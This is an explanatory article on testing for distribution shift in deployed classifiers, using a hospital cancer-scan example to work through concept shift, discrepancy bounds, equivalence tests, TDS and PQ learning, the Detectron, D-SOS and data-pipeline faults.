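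A non-rejection is some evidence against a shift, and its strength depends on the test's power. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a particular shift and no shift are equally likely. If the test has 80% power against that shift, a non-rejection lowers the shift's probability from 50% to about 17%. If the power is 25%, the probability only falls to about 44%.

### Similar outputs from different scans

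More power does not help if the test compares representations whose distribution the shift leaves unchanged. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' scans can therefore be large even when the distance between their representations is small.

If the classifier errs on 10% of ordinary scans and on half of those with breast implants, its error rate rises from 10% to 14% when the share of scans showing implants goes from zero to a tenth. This can happen even if the distribution of its outputs stays exactly the same.

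Differences between the scans can matter even though the classifier's decisions depend only on its outputs, because whether a decision is correct also depends on the diagnosis. For example, among scans with a malignancy score of 0.9, 90% of ordinary scans might be malignant, compared with 60% of those with implants. The guarantee would carry over if the chance of each diagnosis *given the output* were the same at both hospitals. That is a stronger assumption than covariate shift, which only requires the chance of each diagnosis given the whole scan to stay the same. In this example, covariate shift holds but the stronger assumption fails.

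### Two worlds with the same scans

A short proof shows that even a perfect test, with unlimited scans and no loss of information, can't detect a pure concept shift.

In both world A and world B, the second hospital's scans have the same distribution as the first hospital's. In world A, every scan has the same correct diagnosis as it would at the first hospital, but in world B, every correct diagnosis is reversed. A classifier that errs on 5% of scans in world A errs on 95% in world B.

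The analyst has labelled cases from the first hospital and unlabelled scans from the second. Both have the same distribution in the two worlds, so any procedure the analyst applies to them is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. Nothing has changed in world A, so this probability is at most $\alpha$. The procedure's power to detect the reversal in world B is therefore also at most $\alpha$, however many scans there are.

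The argument also holds if pathologists change only some diagnoses, which is more realistic than reversing all of them. If they reclassify one mass in ten, the error rate can rise by up to 10 percentage points with no change in the scans. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions software that flags illegal images. If the law changes, the correct label for an image can change while the image stays the same. The same can happen with the forum post's moral problems, since people may change their minds about the right decision in a situation they have considered before.

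Any repair of the fifth step therefore needs an assumption about the labels that unlabelled data cannot check.

### A bound for an unchanged labelling rule

The simplest such assumption is that $P(y|x)$ is the same at both hospitals. Then we can prove that the deployment error exceeds the training error by at most the total variation distance. ("Training error" here means the risk under the training distribution.)

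Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the policy $h$ errs on input $x$. Since the labelling rule has not changed, $e(x)$ is the same function at both hospitals, and only the frequencies of the inputs differ:

$$R_{test}(h) - R_{train}(h) = \sum_x \big(P_{test}(x) - P_{train}(x)\big)\,e(x) \le \sum_{x:\,P_{test}(x) > P_{train}(x)} \big(P_{test}(x) - P_{train}(x)\big)$$

The inequality holds because $e(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so dropping the negative terms and replacing $e(x)$ with 1 in the others can't make the sum smaller. The new sum is the difference between the two distributions' probabilities that an input is of a kind more common at the second hospital. No other event has a larger difference, so this sum equals the total variation distance. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.

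In the earlier example with a million policies and 10,000 training examples, the finite-class bound limited a policy's risk at the first hospital to 8%, which was 3 percentage points above its observed error. If the total variation distance is 10%, its risk at the second hospital may be as high as 18%. (When 90% of the new scans are like the old ones and 10% are of a new kind, the exact maximum is 17.2%, which happens if the policy errs on every scan of the new kind.)

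An undetected 10% mixture can add 10 points to the bound, about three times the 3 points from learning uncertainty. Training on a million examples would reduce the 3 points to 0.3 but leave the 10 points unchanged. To reduce the shift's share to 3 points, the hospital would need a test that detects a total variation distance of 3%. By the sample-size formula for the accuracy test, that requires about 6,900 held-out scans for 80% power, even with a perfect domain classifier.

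We can now state a correct version of the fifth step. Choose a tolerance $t$, and suppose that the test detects *every* shift with a total variation distance above $t$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \max(\delta, \beta)$, either the test rejects or

$$R_{test}(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + t$$

If the distance is above $t$, the statement can fail only if the test misses the shift. If the distance is $t$ or less, the statement can fail only if the original learning bound fails. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 80% power, the statement holds with probability at least 80%.

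A test that can detect every possible shift needs far too many scans, even when the reference distribution is known exactly. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) cite a requirement on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples to test whether $n$ yes-or-no features are independent fair coin flips, which is about $10^{15}$ samples for 100 features. For continuous features, no finite number is enough. A usable guarantee needs a less demanding notion of distance and a test that requires evidence that the distributions are close.

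### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a set tolerance, and the analyst concludes that the distributions are close only after rejecting that hypothesis. Drug regulators require this kind of evidence for generic drugs. The manufacturer must show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original, and a small trial that finds no significant difference isn't enough.

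To run an equivalence test at the 5% level, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The confidence level is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction. For example, suppose the tolerance for the share of *malignant* predictions is 5 percentage points, and the share is 20% among 1,000 reference scans and 21% among the new ones.

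| New scans | Ordinary test of "no difference" | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Does not reject | −4.2 to +6.2 points | Closeness not established |
| 2,000 | Does not reject | −1.6 to +3.6 points | Difference below 5 points |

The ordinary test gives the same answer in both rows, although 200 scans leave open a difference of 6 points and 2,000 do not.

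If a hospital has few scans, an ordinary test will seldom raise an alarm, so the hospital will keep using the classifier, whereas an equivalence test will seldom clear the classifier for use. The equivalence test's significance level limits the probability of clearing the classifier when the difference exceeds the tolerance, which is the dangerous mistake. However, a hospital with no shift at all may have to wait for clearance. Chen and Lei use a tolerance in the opposite way. Their null hypothesis is that the difference is small, and a rejection shows that it is large.

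An equivalence test still needs a quantity that bounds the model's error. The share of *malignant* predictions does not bound it, because new mistakes in both directions can cancel out and leave the share unchanged. Total variation distance does, but a domain classifier can show only that this distance is large, not that it is small.

### Comparing the hospitals where models disagree

Total variation distance takes every possible event into account, and most are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If every scan from the second hospital has a logo in the corner but is otherwise just like the old ones, the total variation distance is 100% and the bound above is useless. But if none of the candidate policies uses that corner of the image, the logo can't affect any of them.

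*Discrepancy distance*, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2009, only considers events of the form "these two candidate policies disagree". Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, work with a localised version, which fixes one of the two policies to be the one that the hospital actually uses. In its widest form, for a policy $h$ and a set $F$ of candidates, it is

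$$disc_h = \sup_{f \in F}\Big(P_{test}[h(x) \ne f(x)] - P_{train}[h(x) \ne f(x)]\Big)$$

If the correct labelling rule is one of the candidates and has not changed, then $h$ errs exactly where it disagrees with that candidate, so its error can rise by at most $disc_h$. The analyst doesn't need to know which candidate is correct, because $disc_h$ is a supremum over all of them.

This needs far fewer samples, because there are far fewer events to check. Suppose the analyst has a million candidates and 10,000 fresh unlabelled scans from each hospital, and measures how much more often each candidate disagrees with $h$ on the second hospital's scans than on the first's. Hoeffding's inequality and the addition of error probabilities that gave the finite-class bound also apply here. With 95% confidence, all million measurements are within about 4.2 percentage points of their true values, regardless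 of how many pixels the scans have. If the largest measurement is 1 point, $disc_h$ is at most 5.2 points, so a policy whose risk was at most 8% has a risk of at most about 13% at the second hospital. The overall confidence is 90%, since each of the two bounds may fail 5% of the time.

For infinite sets of candidates, $\ln|F|$ is replaced by the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. Bun and colleagues consider tests that only have to detect a difference between two distributions if some function in a limited class has a different average under each. About $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, times a constant, are enough to detect any difference in averages above $\varepsilon$. A *halfspace* is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and for halfspaces on 100 features $d$ is 101. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$,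 $d/\varepsilon^2$ is about 10,000, compared with $10^{15}$ for total variation distance, where the class contains all functions.

Real labelling rules are rarely in the set of candidates, and they may change. The general bound has an extra term for this, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives in the form

$$R_{test}(h) \le R_{train}(h) + \lambda + disc_h, \qquad \lambda = \min_{f \in F}\big(R_{train}(f) + R_{test}(f)\big)$$

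Here $f^*$ is the candidate with the smallest total error on the two distributions, and $\lambda$ is that total error.

1. On the new scans, $h$ can only be wrong where it disagrees with $f^*$ or where $f^*$ is wrong. So $R_{test}(h)$ is at most $P_{test}[h \ne f^*] + R_{test}(f^*)$.
2. By the definition of discrepancy, $P_{test}[h \ne f^*]$ is at most $P_{train}[h \ne f^*] + disc_h$.
3. On the old scans, $h$ and $f^*$ can only disagree where one of them is wrong, so $P_{train}[h \ne f^*]$ is at most $R_{train}(h) + R_{train}(f^*)$.

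Adding these up gives the bound. The $\lambda$ term captures concept shift. In world B, where every diagnosis is reversed, any candidate that is right about an old scan is wrong about the same scan at the new hospital. Its two error rates add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound is vacuous. In world A, $\lambda$ is close to zero if some candidate is accurate. The scans are identical in the two worlds, so we can't determine from unlabelled scans which value of $\lambda$ applies.

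The other difficulty is that every known algorithm for computing discrepancy distance takes exponential time, even for halfspaces. An analyst can check a million candidates one by one, but there are too many halfspaces on 100 features to do that.

### Testable learning with distribution shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing the discrepancy by letting the algorithm refuse. They define a *TDS learner* as an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and then either rejects or accepts and outputs a policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must satisfy two conditions:

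- *Soundness:* if it accepts, the policy's error on the deployment distribution is at most $\varepsilon$.
- *Completeness:* if the two input distributions are equal, it accepts.

Soundness has to hold for every possible deployment distribution. The definition doesn't require the learner to detect shifts. The learner may accept very different inputs as long as the policy is accurate on them, and it has to reject only when it can't certify a low error. An acceptance therefore certifies that the policy has a low error on the deployment inputs, which is what the forum commenter wanted to conclude from a non-rejection.

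One of the theorems, on halfspaces, assumes that the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and that a single halfspace labels every input correctly, both in training and in deployment. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the deployment inputs. Under these conditions, some TDS learner fails at most 1% of the time and has sample size and running time both equal to $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$.

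If both labels occur in the training data, the algorithm locates the halfspace's boundary so precisely that the correct label is uncertain only in a thin region of inputs. It counts how many deployment inputs fall into that region and rejects if there are too many. If practically all the training labels are the same, the boundary lies too far out to locate. The algorithm instead compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features, between the deployment inputs and the Gaussian distribution. If the moments match up to a degree of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, few deployment inputs can lie beyond the boundary, so always predicting the common label is safe.

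The number of examples required is moderate by the standards of learning theory but still large in practice. The theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent. If the exponent were $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, a model with 100 features would need about 40,000 examples for a permitted error of 10% and 1.6 billion for a permitted error of 1%.

The costs for other kinds of policy vary a great deal:

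| Policies | Training inputs | May labels contain errors? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold zero | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | Yes | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | No | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Yes | $d^{\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform yes-or-no features | Yes | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

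Where the labels may contain errors or the labelling rule may change, the learner guarantees only an error of $O(\lambda) + \varepsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS learner can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$, as expected from the two worlds. They also show that certifying a policy can be much harder than learning it. A monotone function of $d$ yes-or-no features is one whose output never falls when a feature switches from "no" to "yes". Known algorithms learn such functions in time roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, but any TDS learner needs roughly $2^{d}$, up to a constant in the exponent.

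The completeness condition is weak in practice. It requires acceptance only when the distributions are exactly equal, so an algorithm that rejects after every trivial change can satisfy it. Since exact equality is rare, such an algorithm would alert the human nearly every time. Later papers give stronger guarantees. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues built *universal* TDS learners for some geometric classes. These learners accept a family of deployment distributions, including some with heavy tails or several peaks, whether or not they are close to the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives *tolerant* learners, which must accept whenever the two input distributions are close in total variation distance.

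### A difference test joined to a learning guarantee

The closest match to the forum comment is a theorem in Stavropoulos's preprint. According to the theorem, combining an ordinary learning algorithm with a difference test of the kind Bun and colleagues study produces a TDS learner. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Learn a policy $h$ from the training data that disagrees with each candidate $f$ no more often, up to a small margin, than the true labels do. A policy with this property is *multiaccurate*, a notion from research on algorithmic fairness, and repeated use of an ordinary learning algorithm can produce one.
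2. Check that $h$ gives the positive label about equally often on the training and deployment inputs.
3. Test whether any function in the class $F$ has a different average on the deployment inputs than on the training inputs.
4. Run the same test on an altered sample, which keeps half of the deployment inputs that $h$ labels positive and replaces everything else with training inputs that have been through a matching selection.
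5. Accept $h$ if it passes every check, and otherwise reject.

The first of these checks is close to the chi-squared test on predicted classes. Together, the three checks certify that $disc_h$ is small, so the deployment error is at most $\lambda$ plus a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

Stavropoulos's new error measure also removes a term from the usual guarantee. If the best candidate errs on 4% of cases and nothing has shifted, $\lambda$ is 8%. The older definition of TDS learning for imperfect labels then allows an error of up to 12% plus $\varepsilon$, and the new one allows up to 8% plus $\varepsilon$. Both exceed the 4% plus $\varepsilon$ bound that ordinary learning theory gives when the analyst can assume no shift.

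Conversely, under mild conditions on $F$, any TDS learner in the new sense can serve as a difference test against $F$. Difference testing is therefore necessary for this kind of guarantee, as well as sufficient when added to learning. (Stavropoulos credits AI tools with helping to identify the connection between the two problems.) The same preprint also shows that, for halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs, any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data, as most standard methods do, needs at least $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ time to meet the new definition.

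### PQ learning

A TDS learner that finds a problem rejects the second hospital's scans altogether. That is wasteful if 90% of them are perfectly ordinary. In *PQ learning*, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, the algorithm can instead abstain on individual inputs. (The name comes from their symbols for the training distribution, $P$, and the deployment distribution, $Q$.)

A PQ learner outputs a policy $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, abstaining on the rest. With high probability, the share of *training* inputs outside $S$ plus the share of *deployment* inputs that are in $S$ and on which $h$ errs must be at most $\varepsilon$. Without the limit on training inputs, an algorithm could meet the definition by always abstaining, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

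Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another policy that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs.
3. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such policy.

This works because the correct labelling rule is in the class by assumption and agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training inputs. If $h$ still made many errors on the remaining deployment inputs, the correct rule would be the kind of policy step 2 looks for, so the search would not have ended. The same idea is the main motivation for the Detectron, a test for harmful shift from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

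Rejectron needs a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained on data from before 2019. A single scan of a patient with COVID-19 might look unremarkable, but a large cluster of similar scans is suspicious.

How often the algorithm abstains in deployment depends on the shift:

$$\text{abstentions on deployment inputs} \le \text{abstentions on training inputs} + \text{total variation distance}$$

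If the software abstains on 1% of the old scans and the total variation distance is 10%, it abstains on at most 11% of the new ones. Under the earlier bound, the same shift could add 10 percentage points of unnoticed errors. Here, it mostly adds scans that the software hands to a radiologist.

This protection requires more data. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ examples of each kind, the combined rate of errors and abstentions is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with about $d/n$ for ordinary learning without a shift. With $d = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is 10% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Imperfect labels also raise the rate. If the best policy errs on 1% of cases under both distributions, a PQ learner can guarantee only a rate on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.

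PQ learning, like the total variation bound, assumes the labelling rule has not changed. It can also treat people unequally. Goldwasser and colleagues mention face classifiers that are inaccurate for dark-skinned people, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. A PQ learner would often abstain on the same people. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data instead. A hospital would have the same problem if the classifier abstained on every woman with implants and those women had to wait longer for a result.

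*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that PQ learning is as hard as learning with one-sided errors in the labels, which experts believe is intractable even for some very simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning if the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. The proof turns a TDS learner into a PQ learner. Whenever the TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished the two distributions, which gives weak evidence about which inputs are new. The PQ learner combines the evidence from many rejections to divide the inputs into regions, then abstains on the regions that contain almost only new inputs.

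This rules out an efficient all-purpose method, even for halfspaces. The same paper gets around the obstacle for halfspaces by letting the algorithm choose inputs and get their labels during training, before it receives any deployment inputs.

### How much of the missing mathematics now exists

The forum commenter was right that "there should be something useful here", but it took a different test from the one in the comment. A plain significance test of $P_{train} = P_{test}$ has no guaranteed power against the shifts that matter. The theorems instead use a test that must detect every shift above a tolerance, within a limited class of differences. This makes it possible to prove a version of "the old guarantees should mostly still apply", where "mostly" means up to an added $\lambda$ and a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

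The efficient algorithms mostly assume a known, simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian, whereas a hospital's is unknown. They also cover only simple classes of model. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, again with conditions on the training inputs, but a modern image classifier is much larger. If its VC dimension is a million, which is modest for such a network, $d/\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ comes to 400 million scans. That figure comes from a worst-case bound, and real shifts may be much easier to detect, but that possibility isn't enough to certify an error rate.

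Without new diagnoses, $\lambda$ remains unknown. If the second hospital had radiologists label 1,000 randomly chosen scans, the classifier's error rate on those scans would be within about 4 percentage points of its true error rate there, with 95% confidence. This calculation requires no assumption about the first hospital.

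## If the test finds a difference, is the model performing worse?

A difference does not necessarily mean the model is performing worse. The change in its error rate depends on which inputs have become more common and how often the model gets them wrong, and a two-sample test measures only the first.

Tumours are harder to see in dense breast tissue than in fatty tissue. Suppose the cancer classifier errs on 4% of scans of fatty tissue and 16% of scans of dense tissue. Suppose also that two other hospitals differ from the first only in how many of their patients have dense tissue.

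| | Scans with dense tissue | Total variation distance from the first hospital | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 50% | – | 10% |
| Second hospital | 20% | 30% | 6.4% |
| Third hospital | 80% | 30% | 13.6% |

The best possible domain classifier is 65% accurate in both comparisons, so the accuracy test needs about the same number of scans to detect either shift. But compared with the first hospital, the cancer classifier does better at the second and makes over a third more mistakes at the third.

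A shift is *harmful* if it raises the model's risk above a tolerance that the user has set, and *benign* otherwise. If the hospitals tolerate an error rate of up to 12%, only the third hospital's shift is harmful.

A shift can also be benign because it changes something the model doesn't use. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, gives the example of images of handwritten digits with the corners blacked out. A simple network classified both the original and altered images with nearly 100% accuracy, probably because the digits are in the middle. Rabanser and colleagues found a benign shift when they divided a collection of photographs of objects by viewing angle. Their tests detected a clear difference between the two parts, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new angles.

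Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the model. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained two kinds of model to diagnose heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied them to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for a model built from decision trees, and from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, for a small neural network. A test that compares only the patients' data would give the same result for both models.

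### How many alarms concern a harmful shift?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a hospital tests its new scans for distribution shift every week. A harmful shift is present in 10% of weeks, a benign one in 30%, and none in the other 60%. The test detects either kind of shift 90% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of the weeks with no shift.

| | Weeks out of 100 | Expected alarms |
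|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 10 | 9 |
| Benign shift | 30 | 27 |
| No shift | 60 | 3 |

Only 9 of the 39 alarms, or about 23%, concern a harmful shift. If radiologists label 200 scans after each alarm, they label 7,800 scans in a hundred weeks, 6,000 of them from weeks when the classifier was performing acceptably.

A stricter significance level barely helps. With $\alpha$ at 1% and the same power, the share of alarms that concern a harmful shift rises to about 25%. Collecting more scans doesn't help either, since even at 100% power only 10 of 43 alarms would concern a harmful shift, which is again 23%. Most of the unnecessary alarms come from benign shifts, which the test correctly detects because the distributions do differ. If the test instead raised an alarm in only 5% of weeks with a benign shift, about two thirds of its alarms would concern a harmful one.

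*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports an example of this problem in classifiers that screen prompts for unsafe content. The false-alarm rate of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly due to creative writing, because the detector reacts to any difference in distribution. Resetting its thresholds on a representative sample of real traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. This treats the current traffic as normal, so somebody must first establish that the classifier handles that traffic well. The second hospital can't do the same check without diagnoses.

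### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan built the Detectron, a test for harmful shift, on the idea behind Rejectron, an algorithm that abstains where equally good classifiers disagree. If several classifiers do equally well on the old data but give different answers on the new scans, the old data do not determine which answers are right for those scans.

1. Start with the deployed classifier $f$, its labelled training data and $n$ unlabelled new scans.
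2. Train a copy $g$ to predict the correct labels on the training data while giving different answers from $f$ on the new scans. Stop if its accuracy on held-out old data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the new scans on which $g$ disagrees with $f$, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five copies or no scans are left.
4. Compute the disagreement rate $\phi$, the share of the new scans on which at least one copy disagreed with $f$.

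In step 2, training minimises the average of two kinds of loss, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{training data}} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{\text{new scans}} \tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x)), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The first loss, $\ell$, is the usual *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability $g$ gives to the correct label. The second, $\tilde{\ell}$, averages the negative logarithm of the probability $g$ gives to each class *except* the one $f$ predicts. It is smallest when $g$ gives no probability to the class $f$ predicts and spreads its probability evenly over the others. With only two classes, $\tilde{\ell}$ is the cross-entropy with $f$'s predicted label reversed.

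The weight $\lambda$ makes correct answers on the training data count more than disagreements on the new scans. Suppose $g$ earns one point for each correct answer on the training data and $\lambda$ points for each disagreement. With 50 new scans and $\lambda = 1/51$, disagreeing on all of them earns 50/51 of a point, less than the one point for another correct answer on the training data. So $g$ should disagree only where it can do so without getting fewer training answers right.

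A flexible network can still learn to disagree with $f$ on some scans from the first hospital by memorising them, so the disagreement rate is only meaningful compared with the rate for unshifted data. To estimate the null distribution, the analyst runs the whole procedure 100 times, each time on $n$ fresh held-out scans from the first hospital. The test rejects if $\phi$ for the new scans exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 rates.

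This calibration lets the Detectron use every new scan both to train the copies and to measure their disagreement, so it doesn't have to split a small sample as a domain classifier does. The calibration runs must use the same sample size and training settings as the real test, but the analyst can do them before any new scans arrive. On a collection of small photographs, training five copies took up to about two minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 runs could take a little over three hours. If the copies train for too long, they eventually disagree with $f$ on everything, including unshifted data, and the test loses its power.

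For each scan, a second version of the test averages the class probabilities from $f$ and its copies and computes the *entropy* of the average, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. It compares the entropies of new and old scans with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, again using the calibration runs to set the threshold.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan tried both versions on three natural shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar-looking photographs, where their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second was from tissue slides from three hospitals to slides from another hospital, where accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The third was the heart-disease shift described above. The table gives the percentage of 100 random samples on which each test rejected at the 5% level.

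| Data and number of new inputs | Class probabilities | Domain classifier | Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 | 7 | 3 | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| Photographs, 20 | 5 | 4 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Photographs, 50 | 12 | 4 | 68 | 83 | 92 |
| Tissue slides, 10 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 97 | 97 |
| Tissue slides, 20 | 38 | 59 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
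| Tissue slides, 50 | 87 | 59 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Heart patients, 10 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 24 | 45 |
| Heart patients, 20 | 22 | 51 | 32 | 57 | 88 |
| Heart patients, 50 | 46 | 98 | 64 | 82 | 100 |

The "ordinary ensemble" is a group of classifiers that differ only in their random starting points and are not trained to disagree. With ten tissue-slide images, the Detectron detected the shift nearly every time, while the best of the other tests, an MMD test with a deep kernel, detected it in 42% of samples. With 10 or 20 photographs, the Detectron's advantage over the ordinary ensemble is too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison on heart patients is slightly unfair because the Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees, while the other tests used a neural network.

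These are impressive results for such small samples, but all three shifts were harmful. A test that detected benign shifts just as often could have produced the same table, and in the invented example, only about 23% of the alarms it gave a hospital would be useful. The calibration runs limit false alarms only when there is no shift. To find out whether the Detectron improves on that percentage, someone would need to measure how often it rejects after benign shifts like the blacked-out corners.

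Its link to accuracy depends on much the same assumptions as Rejectron's, namely that the labelling rule has not changed and that the copies can learn something close to the correct rule.

The link does not hold if the type of model is too simple. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan illustrate this with two classes of points on a plane, separated by a curve. If the copies can only separate the classes with straight lines, none of them can fit the training data and also disagree on a distant group of new points, so the test has no disagreement to detect. They consider this limitation unavoidable but point out that a model this simple will often do poorly on the old data too, so people are less likely to deploy it.

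Very flexible models have the opposite problem. In the same example, curves of higher degree can fit the training data and still disagree about points close to it. The deployed classifier may be right about all those points, since a disagreement shows only that another classifier that does well on the training data gives a different answer. The paper's formal definition of harmful shift has the same weakness. It requires only that models with a low loss on the old data disagree more often on the new data, so a shift can count as "harmful" even if the deployed model makes no additional mistakes.

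### Testing whether the new sample is worse

Another approach changes the null hypothesis. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) presents D-SOS, a test whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively *worse* than the reference sample, even if the two differ. The analyst defines "worse" by choosing an *outlier score*, a number that is higher for more worrying inputs.

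The score could measure how isolated an input is from the training data, or how uncertain the model's prediction is. It could also be the model's actual error, but that requires labels. If the score is a domain classifier's estimate of the probability that an input is new, D-SOS is close to an ordinary test for any difference.

For each threshold $s$, the *contamination rate* $C_{new}(s)$ is the share of new inputs that score above $s$. Let $F_{ref}(s)$ be the share of reference inputs that score $s$ or less. The test statistic is a weighted average of the contamination rate over the reference scores:

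$$T = \int C_{new}(s)\,F_{ref}(s)^2\,dF_{ref}(s)$$

The weight $F_{ref}(s)^2$ is 0.25 at the median reference score and 0.81 at the 90th percentile, so changes among the most unusual inputs count most. If the two samples have the same distribution of scores, $T$ is about 1/12, or 0.083. If 10% of the new scans are more unusual than any old one and the rest are like the old ones, $T$ rises to 0.108. If instead the most ordinary quarter of the scans become slightly less ordinary, so that their scores move into the next quarter of the range, $T$ rises only to 0.088, even though more than twice as many scans are affected.

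The analyst can get the p-value by shuffling, and rejects only when $T$ is large, so a new sample with fewer outliers than the reference sample does not raise an alarm. But "not substantively worse" does not include a tolerance, as an equivalence test would, so with enough scans even a tiny increase in $T$ becomes significant.

D-SOS assumes that the model does worse on inputs with higher scores. An example with 150 iris flowers of three species shows that the result can depend on which score is used. After a random split into training and test sets, a domain classifier found a difference with a p-value of about 0.004, probably because the species proportions differed by chance. D-SOS found no evidence that the test set was worse, whether it used scores for isolation, prediction error or uncertainty. In another split, the test set contained only typical flowers. D-SOS again found no evidence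 of a problem with the isolation score, but it did with the error and uncertainty scores. Some of the most typical flowers lay near the boundary between two similar species, where the species classifier often makes mistakes.

The third hospital's shift would break the link in the same way. Dense tissue is familiar to the classifier, since half of the first hospital's scans show it. But dense scans are difficult to classify, so more of them raise the error rate without adding outliers. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested this kind of change with samples of only ordinary data points, in different proportions. In the cleanest cases, its outlier-type statistic did not detect the change, while MMD tests and domain classifiers did. When the new data contained points of an unfamiliar kind, the statistic did about as well as those tests.

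An uncertainty score might detect the third hospital's problem if the classifier is less certain about dense tissue, but it would fail if the classifier were confidently wrong. An analyst can also train a second model on old labelled data to predict the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this for monitoring over time. Its estimates explain less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but they are still useful for picking out high-error inputs.

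### When the data pipeline is at fault

Suppose the second hospital updates its software, and the new version exports every scan with the wrong brightness scale. A test will quickly detect the change, and the cancer classifier may well make more mistakes. New diagnoses would confirm that, but they wouldn't correct the scans. Retraining the classifier on the faulty scans would adapt it to an error that should be fixed in the software.

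*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the *data pipeline*, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Either cause can produce the same drop in customers' recorded listening. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, which has no effect on how many cancel.

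Without new labels, a company can try to estimate the model's performance from old labelled cases, but it has to assume which of the two causes applies. Importance weighting, the reweighting method that Amodei and colleagues discuss, is appropriate if the population has changed. A method based on *optimal transport* pairs new customers with old ones and carries over the old labels, on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. Leest and colleagues compared the methods' estimates of the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged customers who cancel with the share of cancelling customers whom the model flags. The table gives the average error of the estimates.

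| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumed cause was wrong, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Neither did better than that assumption when both causes were present.

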